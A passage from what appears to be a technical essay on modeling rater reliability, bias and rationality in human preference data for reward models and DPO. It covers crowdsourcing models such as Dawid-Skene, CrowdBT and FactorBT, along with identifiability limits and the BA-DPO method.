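That assumption suits raters with a shared utility better than raters with different values, because raters who share a utility would all endorse the same label on reflection. But *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists two further conditions for the best-known model. Each rater must behave the same way throughout, and for a given true label the raters' errors must be independent of each other.

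A strict rater roughly meets both conditions. Raters who look for errors do not, because they all misjudge the same outputs, ambitious answers with a few flaws. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and all three call an output good. If their errors are independent and good and bad outputs are equally common, the odds that the output is good are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If they share a habit and always err together, the odds are only 4 to 1.

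### Dawid and Skene's model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published their model in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the move from majority votes to such models as a milestone.

The model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater assigns each label for each true label. With two labels, two numbers per rater are enough to fill in the matrix.

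| Rater | Says "good" when the output is good | Says "good" when the output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 5% |
| Lenient | 95% | 50% |

Write $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ for the chance that rater $j$ gives label $y$ when the true label is $t$, and $\pi_t$ for the share of outputs whose true label is $t$. The probability of each true label is then

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_j}}$$

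Suppose two lenient raters say "good" and a strict rater says "bad". If the output is good, the chance of these three labels is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.361. If it is bad, the chance is 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.238. With even prior odds, the output has a 60% chance of being good. A majority vote would record it as "good" in the training data, without the uncertainty.

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that a fitted model of this kind amounts to a weighted vote. The weight depends on the label as well as the rater. A "good" from the strict rater multiplies the odds by 12, while one from a lenient rater multiplies them by only 1.9. A "bad" from a lenient rater divides the odds by 10, while one from the strict rater divides them by 2.4.

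### Estimating the matrices

In practice, developers know neither the confusion matrices nor the true labels. Dawid and Skene estimated both with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between them:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gave each label to outputs of each kind. Count the share of good outputs as well.
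3. Put these rates into the formula to get a new probability for every output.
4. Repeat the counting with fractions, so that an output with a 60% chance of being good counts as 0.6 of a good output and 0.4 of a bad one. Stop when the numbers settle.

The table follows the algorithm for two lenient raters and one strict rater who judge an unlimited number of outputs, half of them good. Each pair of rates shows how often a rater calls good outputs "good" and how often the rater calls bad outputs "good". The last column shows the probability that an output is good when both lenient raters call it good and the strict rater calls it bad.

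| Estimates | Share of good outputs | Strict rater | Lenient raters | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 62% | 52%, 2% | 97%, 34% | 87% |
| After two rounds | 60% | 52%, 3% | 95%, 39% | 81% |
| True values | 50% | 60%, 5% | 95%, 50% | 60% |

The majority vote counts too many outputs as good because the lenient raters dominate it, and later rounds gradually correct this. Each round makes the observed labels more probable under the model, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* notes that the quality of the result is hard to characterize in general.

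Dawid and Skene's model needs much more data for longer scales. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) explains that the model treats scores as separate categories, so a seven-point scale requires 42 free parameters per rater. The model can't use the fact that a rater who gives 5s to outputs worth a 6 probably also gives 4s to outputs worth a 5. The many-facet Rasch model captures this pattern with a single severity parameter per rater. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) identifies overfitting as a drawback of Dawid and Skene's model and proposes variants to overcome it.

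### Two simpler models

Whitehill and colleagues introduced GLAD in 2009. It accounts for differences in item difficulty, which Dawid and Skene left out. The chance that rater $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is $\sigma(a_j e_i)$, where $a_j$ is the rater's ability and $e_i$ is how easy the item is. An ability of zero means the rater is guessing, and a negative ability means the rater tends to pick the wrong label.

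GLAD describes each rater with one number. If half of the outputs are good, the strict rater is right 77.5% of the time and the lenient rater 72.5%. With items of equal difficulty, GLAD would therefore treat them as nearly equal in ability, even though they err in opposite directions. A "good" from the strict rater would multiply the odds that the output is good by 3.4, when it should multiply them by 12.

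MACE (Hovy et al., 2013) models a rater who sometimes reports the true label and otherwise picks a label without regard to the item. Each rater has a probability of reporting the true label and a probability of picking each label otherwise. With two labels, the model reproduces the strict and lenient raters exactly. The strict rater reports the true label 55% of the time and says "bad" in 89% of the remaining cases, while the lenient rater reports the true label 45% of the time and says "good" in 91% of the remaining cases.

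So MACE would also give the output with the split vote a 60% chance of being good. But a developer who takes MACE's numbers literally will conclude that the strict rater doesn't look at 45% of the outputs, and might dismiss someone who reads every one carefully.

| Model | Numbers for each rater | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | A full confusion matrix | Severity, centrality, reversed labels | Items of different difficulty |
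| GLAD | One ability | Carelessness, reversed labels, items of different difficulty | A strict and a lenient rater with the same overall accuracy |
| MACE | A chance of reporting the truth, and favorite labels | Carelessness, pressing the same button every time | Scores that are always one point too low, reversed labels, items of different difficulty |

None of the three can represent a rater whose errors depend on what kind of output they are judging. That would require describing outputs by features such as the number of mistakes they contain.

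### Reliability in pairwise comparisons

CrowdBT, from 2013, brings a reliability parameter into the Bradley-Terry model. Rater $j$ prefers A to B with probability

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \eta_j\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1 - \eta_j)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

A rater with reliability $\eta_j = 1$ follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with 0.5 answers at random, and one with 0 reports the opposite of their judgment. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes CrowdBT as combining Dawid and Skene's model with Bradley-Terry, and cautions that even a fully reliable rater sometimes prefers the worse item.

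*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the amount of noise differ between raters. In this model, a rater sees each item's true score plus random noise that has been divided by the rater's accuracy, and picks the item that looks better. With one common choice of noise, rater $j$ prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\beta_j(r_A - r_B))$, so the rater's accuracy $\beta_j$ is the rationality parameter. With normally distributed noise, a cumulative normal curve replaces the logistic one.

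These models differ most on easy pairs. When the gap in reward is 1, a rater with a reliability of 0.8 under CrowdBT and a rater with a rationality of 0.57 under the heterogeneous model both pick the better output 64% of the time. When the gap is 4, the CrowdBT rater picks it 79% of the time and the other rater 91%. CrowdBT suits raters who click carelessly even when the answer is obvious, while the heterogeneous model suits raters who struggle with fine distinctions. The heterogeneous model also extends naturally to rankings of several outputs, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT.

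Estimating rationality in this way removes the distortion caused by averaging different logistic curves, if the estimates are good. Jin and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons of 20 items by nine raters, three of whom could be more accurate than the rest. The last three columns show Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Rationality of three raters | Rationality of six raters | Comparisons collected | Plain Bradley-Terry | CrowdBT | Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry |
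|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 20% | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.702 |

Rater-specific estimates help a lot when raters differ greatly and there are enough comparisons. When data is scarce, errors in the estimates can outweigh the benefit of the correction.

On real data, the gain from modeling rater reliability can be tiny. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on about 250,000 judgments from 4,091 workers of which of two faces is older. Plain Bradley-Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the best method, the paper's own algorithm for estimating rationality, ordered 79.2%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences, so probably few bad raters remained. On a smaller dataset about which of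 two texts is harder to read, plain Bradley-Terry reached 68.0% and CrowdBT 70.0%.

Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers to the face data until they made up 44% of the raters. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side and some gave reversed answers. The accuracy of plain Bradley-Terry dropped substantially, while methods that estimate rationality were the most robust. This is good evidence that these methods protect against spam, but little evidence of how they handle honest raters with different habits.

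### Raters who favor one side

People who compare two items tend to favor one position on the screen, often the left. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) argue in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* that CrowdBT can't extract any information from such biased answers. CrowdBT gives a biased rater a reliability near 0.5. At exactly 0.5, its formula gives both answers equal probability whatever the rewards are, so the rater's choices don't affect the reward estimates.

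Their alternative, FactorBT, models the bias directly:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = w_j\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1 - w_j)\,\sigma(b_j \cdot x)$$

Rater $j$ judges quality with probability $w_j$ and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features $x$ of the task, such as which item is on the left. The numbers in $b_j$ measure how strongly each feature attracts this rater.

Suppose the true gap in reward between two outputs is 1, and a rater judges quality 60% of the time and otherwise picks the left output nine times out of ten. The rater picks the left output 80% of the time if it is better and 52% of the time if it is worse. Choosing left therefore favors the left output by only 1.5 to 1, but choosing right is stronger evidence because it goes against the rater's habit, and it favors the right output by 2.4 to 1.

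The argument against CrowdBT is too strong for this rater. If the answers' left and right positions are random, CrowdBT would give the rater a reliability of 0.8 and treat every choice as evidence of 1.8 to 1, which keeps most of the information. No model, including CrowdBT, can learn which answers are better from a rater who always clicks left. The danger is greater when positions are not random. If a new chatbot's answers appear on the left more often than the old one's, raters' shared preference for the left will look like a preference for the new chatbot.

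Bugakova and colleagues tested FactorBT on the texts of different reading difficulty, where it was the most accurate method and the only stable one when they added spammers who always chose the first text. They also had workers compare Google's first page of search results with the fifth page from Yandex, a rival search engine. The workers came from Yandex's own crowdsourcing platform and could sometimes recognize the design of Yandex's results. As they added spammers who always chose the result on the left, only FactorBT and plain Bradley-Terry always ranked Google's first page higher.

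FactorBT does not always do better than CrowdBT, though. In another search test, which mixed left-clicking spammers with spammers who always favored Yandex, CrowdBT was steadier. Shejole and colleagues also found CrowdBT slightly ahead on their version of the reading data, with 70.0% to FactorBT's 69.5%.

FactorBT also requires developers to specify in advance which features are irrelevant. Screen position is an uncontroversial choice, but length is harder to classify because a rater's preference about it can be either a strategy or a value.

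### Letting rationality vary in a reward model

The crowdsourcing models assign a separate score to each item in a fixed list, whereas a reward model has to score text that no rater has seen. Liu and colleagues combined a reward model with a formula that predicts a rater's rationality from their background, including age, education, religion and familiarity with language models. They took 42,306 pairs from the first turn of each PRISM conversation and scored outputs with a linear function of an embedding from OPT-1.3B, a small language model.

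Doubling every rationality and halving every reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so the method must fix one coefficient of the rationality formula in advance. It then alternates between improving the reward and improving the formula. Rationality was 0.28 higher for raters aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models than for the baseline familiarity group. The effect of fluent English was only 0.009. If the baseline rationality were 1, an increase of 0.28 would raise the share of correct choices from 73% to 78% on a pair whose rewards differ by 1.

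Using background information such as age and education makes it possible to estimate rationality for people with few judgments, but the method can't distinguish a careful rater from a careless one with the same profile, because both get the same value. The published confidence intervals also assume independent pairs, although each person contributed about 28 on average, so the smallest effects may not be real. Liu and colleagues also showed that accounting for uncertainty in the reward helps when choosing the best of several answers, but both methods they compared used the same reward model, so the comparison doesn't test the rationality formula.

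Rationality can also vary from one judgment to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced a choice, and set

$$\beta = \sigma\left(k(\theta - D)\right)$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply rationality falls around it. The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose. If a question invites the gambler's fallacy and the rater avoids it, their judgment keeps its full influence.

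The main experiment used about 29,000 cases from a dataset of cognitive biases. Each case paired an unbiased answer with a biased one, and three out of four simulated labels favored the biased answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model.

| Biased labels per unbiased label | Correct answers, fixed rationality | Correct answers, varying rationality |
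|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Mistral-7B gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before any of this training. The method can overturn a majority. Suppose biased choices get a rationality of 0.2 and unbiased ones 0.8. When two answers start with equal rewards, each judgment pushes the rewards apart in proportion to its rationality. Three biased judgments for one answer then push with a total of 0.6, which is less than the 0.8 from a single unbiased judgment for the other.

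Most of the useful information comes from the language model that detects bias, which identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs after a small calibration. Where it was right more than 85% of the time, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points, and where it was close to guessing, the trained model barely improved. The method was compared only with fixed and random rationality, so it is unclear what the simulated raters' labels contributed. A reward model trained directly on the bias detector's choices might have done as well.

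These questions also had correct answers, but most chatbot prompts don't, so the detector might classify an unusual but reasonable preference as a bias when applied to them. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they override people's choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

### Finding a consensus in conflicting labels

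Huang and colleagues apply Dawid and Skene's model to chatbot preferences, with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. They fitted it to 10,461 response pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2, then dropped every pair whose most probable label was a tie. They trained language models on the remaining pairs with Direct Preference Optimization and two related methods.

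Pairs on which reliable raters agree also count for more in training. If four equally reliable raters are unanimous, the pair gets a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.59 for a 3–1 split and 0.50 for an even split.

The method raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The win rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger model, fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Both models improved on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions.

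Part of the benefit seems to come from leaving out close calls. The estimated labels had ties on 29% of MultiPref pairs, compared with 12% when every rater had an equal vote. Removing the pairs that raters felt least sure about raised Llama's score on Arena-Hard to 45.2%, almost as high as the 45.4% that the reliability model reached without the extra weighting. The reliability model led more clearly on AlpacaEval after a correction for length, 37.5% to 36.1%.

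The reliability score can penalize a harmless strategy. Huang and colleagues average how often a rater is right when A is better, when B is better and when the two are tied. A rater who always identifies the better output but never declares a tie gets (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. The mean score on MultiPref was 0.65, so a low score could reflect a reluctance to declare ties rather than poor judgment. Most of the lowest scores belonged to raters with very few labels, whose estimates need shrinkage.

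### Raters worth reversing

A rater who consistently picks the worse output provides useful information if the reward model can learn to reverse their choices. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each rater's rationality with a trust value that can be negative. The method learns these values together with the reward model from comparisons of short clips of simulated robots. The raters were also simulated, and no two of them judged the same pair.

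In the main tests, one rater in four gave reversed judgments. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, while the same learner stayed near zero when it treated all raters as equally reliable. The gap between methods narrowed when a random rater replaced the reversed one. In a separate walking task with 500 comparisons, feedback from two reliable raters, two random ones and one reversed one produced an average return of 533. With a third random rater in place of the reversed one, the average was 263, though each average comes from only five runs.

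The method depends on most raters being reliable. Reversing the reward and every trust value together leaves the predictions unchanged, so the method needs some way to choose between the two directions. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal rewards and equal trust in every rater, so the larger group determines the direction. In 200 simulations with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, the reward always had the correct direction. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it never did.

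Reversal doesn't suit most feedback strategies. A rater who counts errors still gets many pairs right, and reversing all their choices would make those correct judgments wrong. Even a simulated rater whose choices were reversed only part of the time ended up with little trust rather than negative trust.

### Do reliability models silence a consistent minority?

Critics can object that these models' reliability estimates mostly measure agreement with other raters. Even careful raters would then lose influence if few others judged the way they do.

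This can go badly wrong in the earlier pool, where 60% of raters focus on errors and pick a cautious answer over a better, ambitious one. Suppose many raters judge every pair, splitting this way on half of the pairs and all picking the better output on the rest.

A reliability model that starts from the majority vote will treat the error-focused raters' choices as correct. The other raters match those choices on only half of the pairs, no better than chance, so a model with one reliability number per rater will give them no weight. Pooling without these weights would have put the cautious answer 0.41 ahead in reward. With them, the gap becomes much larger because the remaining raters all agree, even though the excluded raters were right.

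The best reply builds on Kennedy and colleagues' point that a model can correct for consistent severity. Dawid and Skene's model also does this. A strict rater in a pool of lenient ones often disagrees with the majority, but the model treats that rater's "good" as stronger evidence than anyone else's. A minority that differs only in how it uses the labels therefore keeps its influence and may even gain some.

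This reply doesn't help the minority in the example, because their disagreement depends on features of the outputs as well as the true label. If 30% of raters were error-focused instead, reliability weighting would help by removing a distortion. The objection is right about the mechanism, but whether the result is harmful depends on which group has the misleading habit. Hosseini and colleagues mention Crowd-PrefRL, a method that can identify minority viewpoints, but in its tests every user judged every pair, which would be expensive for a large preference dataset.

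If some of the low-scoring raters have judged the same pairs, developers can run an easier check before they discount anyone, which is to measure how often those raters agree with each other. Two raters who flip coins agree with each other half of the time. In the example, two minority raters match the majority only half of the time, as coin flippers would, but they agree with each other on every pair.

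## Whether the data can separate strategy from values

Raters in a minority who agree with each other aren't guessing, but they may share either a habit or a value. More judgments of the same kind would measure their disagreement with the majority more precisely without explaining it. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A judgment depends both on how much the rater values each output and on the strategy that turns those values into a judgment.
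2. Different combinations of values and strategy produce exactly the same judgments.
3. So the judgments alone, however many there are, cannot show which combination is right.

Suppose a rater picks the shorter of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The rater may value brevity by 1. They may not care about length but tire of long answers and have a habit of picking shorter ones, which adds 1 to the shorter answer. Or they may value long answers by 1 and have a habit that adds 2 to the shorter answer.

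The first premise follows from the definition of a feedback strategy. The second depends on which strategies we consider possible. If strategies could only add a constant to all of a rater's scores, we could easily infer the rater's values from comparisons. But we can't infer anything about the rater's values from their judgments if a strategy can be anything.

### Any reward fits any behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves the second premise in its most general form. The paper describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the reward into behavior, $\pi = p(R)$. A feedback strategy is a planner whose behavior consists of judgments. The first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. This is true because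 a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behavior.

Nobody would believe in such a planner, and the obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to a rater, they are:

- The rater wants nothing and gives these judgments by reflex.
- The rater's only wish is to give exactly these judgments, and they succeed every time.
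- The rater's only wish is to avoid giving these judgments, and they fail every time.

Each of these explanations is barely longer than a list of the judgments. A believable explanation would need much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay and why that effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates one argument for it, that a reward and a planner together contain more information than the behavior they produce. But a short computer program that prints a long table of numbers also contains information the table lacks, such as how the numbers came about, and it may still be the shortest description of the table. Likewise, a believable account of a rater could be complicated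 and still be the simplest way to generate their judgments.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out reversed ones, however. If a rater who wants accurate answers and picks them fits the data, so does a rater who wants inaccurate answers and always acts against their own wishes, and the second explanation is hardly longer. To rule it out, we need an assumption about people that the data doesn't contain, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Without one, for any policy a developer trains, some reward function compatible with the behavior makes the policy's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

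### What modest assumptions restore

Critics of this pessimism point out that we know something about people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) considers three assumptions, each with a counterpart for raters.

| Assumption about the planner | Counterpart for raters |
|---|---|
| It stays the same across similar tasks | A rater has the same habits with similar outputs |
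| It is close to optimal | A rater usually picks the better output |
| The reward is known on some tasks | Developers know the right judgment for some outputs |

The first assumption is not enough by itself, because someone who always acts against their own wishes is also consistent. Adding either of the other assumptions rules that person out.

Shah and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. They trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned and used it to infer the agents' rewards. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned imprecisely, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, so an exact model with slightly wrong assumptions did better overall.

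When developers do know a rater's strategy, it can even help them infer the rater's values. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that the way people depart from rationality carries extra information about what they want. For example, a rater who never makes mistakes always picks the better output, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so their choices reveal only which one is better. A rater with a known rationality of 1 picks it 73% of the time if the gap in quality is 1 and 88% if the gap is 2, so how often they make mistakes reveals the size of the gap. This requires a strategy that responds to quality, unlike always clicking on the left answer.

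As the critics say, a few plausible assumptions rule out the absurd explanations, but two ordinary ones remain. One rater may favor formatted answers because headings make them more useful, and another because headings make them quicker to judge. Both raters have steady habits and usually pick the better output.

If we assume that all raters share a utility, any stable difference between them must come from strategy. This assumption doesn't settle how to treat a tendency that they all have.

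### A bias term for each rater

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, work out exactly how much the votes determine in such a case. Their method, bias-adjusted Direct Preference Optimization, requires developers to declare an attribute that they think sways raters, such as formatting. Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if output $y$ has the attribute and 0 otherwise. Rater $j$ then judges each output as if its reward were $r(y) + b_j\,\delta(y)$, where $b_j$ is the rater's bias:

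$$P_j(y \succ y') = \sigma\left(r(y) - r(y') + b_j\,[\delta(y) - \delta(y')]\right)$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) measures an output's reward by how much more likely the policy has made that output than the starting model did. For judgment $i$, the policy's margin between the winner and the loser is

$$m_i = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_i^{+})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{+})} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_i^{-})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{-})}$$

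and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\left(m_i + b_{j(i)}\,[\delta(y_i^{+}) - \delta(y_i^{-})]\right)$$

where $j(i)$ is the rater who made judgment $i$. Unlike the standard loss, this one has an index for people. With every bias set to zero, it becomes ordinary DPO.

Training adjusts the policy and the raters' biases together, but only the policy generates answers afterwards. A rater's bias changes how much weight each of their judgments has in updating the policy. At the start of training, when all margins are zero, a judgment from an unbiased rater has a weight of 0.5. If a rater has a bias of 1 towards formatting, choosing a formatted answer over an unformatted one has a weight of only 0.27, because the bias already explains much of the choice, while the opposite choice has a weight of 0.73.

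### What the votes determine

Suppose two raters compare a formatted answer with an unformatted one that is otherwise just as good. Two explanations of their votes are possible.

| Explanation | Reward for formatting | Rater 1's bias | Rater 2's bias | Rater 1 picks formatted | Rater 2 picks formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting is worth something | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 82% |
| Formatting is worth nothing | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 73% | 82% |

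Only the sum of the reward and the rater's bias affects a vote, and the sums are 1 and 1.5 in both rows. If both answers are formatted or neither is, the reward for formatting and the bias both drop out of the comparison. So no vote on any pair could favor one explanation over the other.

The policies are very different, though. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\tau$ is 0.1, the policy under the first explanation gives the formatted answer more than 99.99% of their combined probability, while the policy under the second keeps them equally likely.

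Ferrara and colleagues prove that if the pool of raters is connected, the bias terms introduce only one new ambiguity, which is that we can add any constant to the reward for the attribute if we subtract it from every rater's bias. The votes determine everything else, apart from changes that ordinary DPO can't detect either. We can therefore tell from the votes that Rater 2's bias is 0.5 higher than Rater 1's, but not how high either bias is.

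To see why, suppose a second explanation fits the votes equally well but lowers a formatted answer's reward lead over its unformatted alternative by 1. Everyone who judged that pair must then have 1 more point of bias toward formatting, because their votes haven't changed. The formatted answer's lead must also fall by 1 in every other such pair these raters judged, which raises the bias of everyone else who judged those pairs by 1. In a connected pool, the shift reaches every rater.

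Two raters have a direct link if they both judged at least one pair in which only one output has the attribute. The pool is connected if a chain of these links joins every two raters. Suppose two raters judge only poems and two others judge only computer code, so no link joins the groups. The votes determine the difference in bias between raters in the same group, but not either group's overall level of bias. If the poetry raters pick formatted answers more often, they may be more biased toward formatting, or formatting may be more useful in poems than in code.

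A linked design therefore matters for comparisons as well as scores. MultiPref's raters share pairs, but no two PRISM raters are linked. A policy that treats formatting alike in poems and code could still connect separate groups, but the connection would rest on an assumption about the outputs rather than on the votes.

The theorem also doesn't show what the difference of 0.5 means. Ferrara and colleagues call it bias because the developers have declared that formatting shouldn't count. But if Rater 2 benefits more from formatted answers, the same 0.5 is a difference in values.

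### Planted names and real preferences for length

Ferrara and colleagues first tested BA-DPO on data with a known bias. They signed chatbot answers with first names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated raters then voted, four on each pair of answers. Their average bias was about 1 towards women's names and about 1 towards Black names, though one group of 20 slightly favoured white names. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a larger one, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the probability that each policy gave to each kind of name. The brackets show the share of DPO's shift that BA-DPO removed.

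| Model | Method | Women's names | Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Starting model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Qwen | DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen | BA-DPO, one bias for all raters | 0.55 (89%) | 0.61 (81%) |
| Qwen | BA-DPO, average bias plus individual deviations | 0.54 (91%) | 0.60 (83%) |
| Llama | Starting model | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama | DPO | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Llama | BA-DPO, one bias for all raters | 0.49 (95%) | 0.56 (93%) |
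| Llama | BA-DPO, average bias plus individual deviations | 0.49 (95%) | 0.55 (93%) |

A moderate bias in the votes became near certainty in the policy, and BA-DPO removed most of the bias from the policy. However, the simulated raters followed the same formula that the method assumes, and the names had no real value to anyone. The small model's starting point was also balanced by design, so returning to it was the right answer.

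Knowing who cast each vote made almost no difference to the policy, but it did help describe the raters. The biases estimated for individual raters correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. On pairs that differed in race, they predicted 69% of the dissenting group's held-out votes, while a single bias shared by all raters did no better than chance.

Developers also have to declare every relevant attribute. When the team declared only gender, the small model still gave Black names a probability of 0.99, and the method removed only 28% of the shift on gender.

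The second test used the 227 real raters of MultiPref, with length as the declared attribute. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer, and long answers won 73% of the time. The "gap" in the table is how much more accurately the policy predicts new votes when the answers differ in length than when they don't.

| Method | Qwen: tokens per answer | Qwen: gap | Llama: tokens per answer | Llama: gap |
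|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for all raters | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| BA-DPO, average bias plus individual deviations | 335 | 0.00 | 347 | 0.05 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening. Nobody planted a bias here, so there is no correct length to compare this with, and Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer is sometimes better. They use the gap to judge whether training stopped at the right point, and treat zero as ideal. But if raters prefer long answers partly because those answers are more helpful, a policy with the right values should predict votes better when length differs, so zero is the right goal only if length has no value.

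The same problem affects a comparison with R-DPO, an older method that adds a fixed length penalty. R-DPO removed 77% of the lengthening in the small model and 89% in the large one, with a gap of about −0.04. Ferrara and colleagues consider this overcorrection. Someone who thinks long answers are mostly padding could disagree, and the votes would not disprove that view.

### Choosing the anchor is a normative decision

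The votes don't determine the common level of bias, so something else has to set it. Ferrara and colleagues call this the anchor. Their default anchor is the starting model, so the trained policy uses the attribute about as often as the starting model did. The alternative is a target, such as women's names in half of all signatures.

The default results from how training proceeds, since nothing in the loss favors it. The bias term starts at zero and usually learns quickly enough to absorb the raters' shared tendency before the policy does. In one check with the planted names, BA-DPO removed 93% of the shift for gender and 84% for race, but only 72% and 55% when the policy's learning rate was quadrupled.

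How developers write the biases also matters. In a separate set of runs on MultiPref, an average bias plus individual deviations removed 54% of the lengthening. Giving each rater a free bias removed only 17%, although both versions can represent the same biases. A free bias learns only from its own rater's votes, so the average moves slowly and the policy learns the preference for length first. Shuffling the rater identities gave almost the same result as the free biases, 16%.

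The team took the small DPO policy that nearly always signed with women's names and trained it further on its own answers, without any votes, toward a target probability of women's names. With a target of 0.5, the probability averaged 0.50 over three runs. Targets of 0.3 and 0.7 gave 0.26 and 0.68. In theory, each of these policies fits the original votes equally well once the raters' biases shift to match.

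Ferrara and colleagues say that the choice of anchor is normative and should involve the people it affects. Many people would accept an even split as fair for names, but length has no obvious fair value, and the starting model's average length is largely an accident of its earlier training.

They also suggest that votes from a few raters known to be unbiased would determine the level. This would work for names, where we can be fairly sure that an unbiased rater ignores the signature. For length, developers would have to know how much a longer answer is worth before they could tell which raters are unbiased.

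### The same ambiguity in other models

The data also cannot determine similar quantities in the other models of rater behavior. Each row of the table describes two changes that cancel out, so the predicted judgments stay the same.

| Change in the reward | Change in every rater | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs are worth 1 point less | Severity falls by 1 | None |
| All gaps between outputs double | Rationality halves | The same as halving the drift penalty |
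| Outputs with one attribute are worth 1 point more | Bias towards the attribute falls by 1 | More outputs with the attribute |
| Good and bad outputs swap places | Trust changes sign | Reversed |

The first row means that scores from a uniformly strict pool look exactly like accurate scores for poor outputs. If every rater takes off a point, outputs worth 5 get a 4. The ranking and the policy don't change, but a developer who releases a model only when its average score reaches 4.5 would hold back a good one. The last row applies to models with signed trust values, for which Hosseini and colleagues prove that the common sign can't be determined from the votes.

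Recording how long raters take to decide, as well as what they choose, can remove some of these ambiguities. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses these times with the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The evidence reaches the threshold sooner when the preference is strong.

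In the standard version of this model, decision times can distinguish raters whose choices look the same. Suppose two raters both pick the better output 73% of the time. One has a strong preference and a low threshold, so decides quickly. The other has a preference half as strong and a threshold twice as high, and takes four times as long on average.

Sun and colleagues tested whether response times improve predictions of choices, using data from 42 people choosing between gambles for food. Given 16 choices, their model predicted new people's choices correctly 70.5% of the time with response times and 63.1% without. They also prove that their model cannot always learn a new person's preferences from choices alone. This limit comes from the model's simple architecture, which must decode the choices with one fixed linear formula. With enough varied choices, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would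 recover the same preferences.

Response times would be harder to use for chatbot answers, because raters spend much of that time reading. They would also not show why a rater prefers formatted answers, since raters can choose as quickly from habit as from conviction.

### What personalized reward models learn

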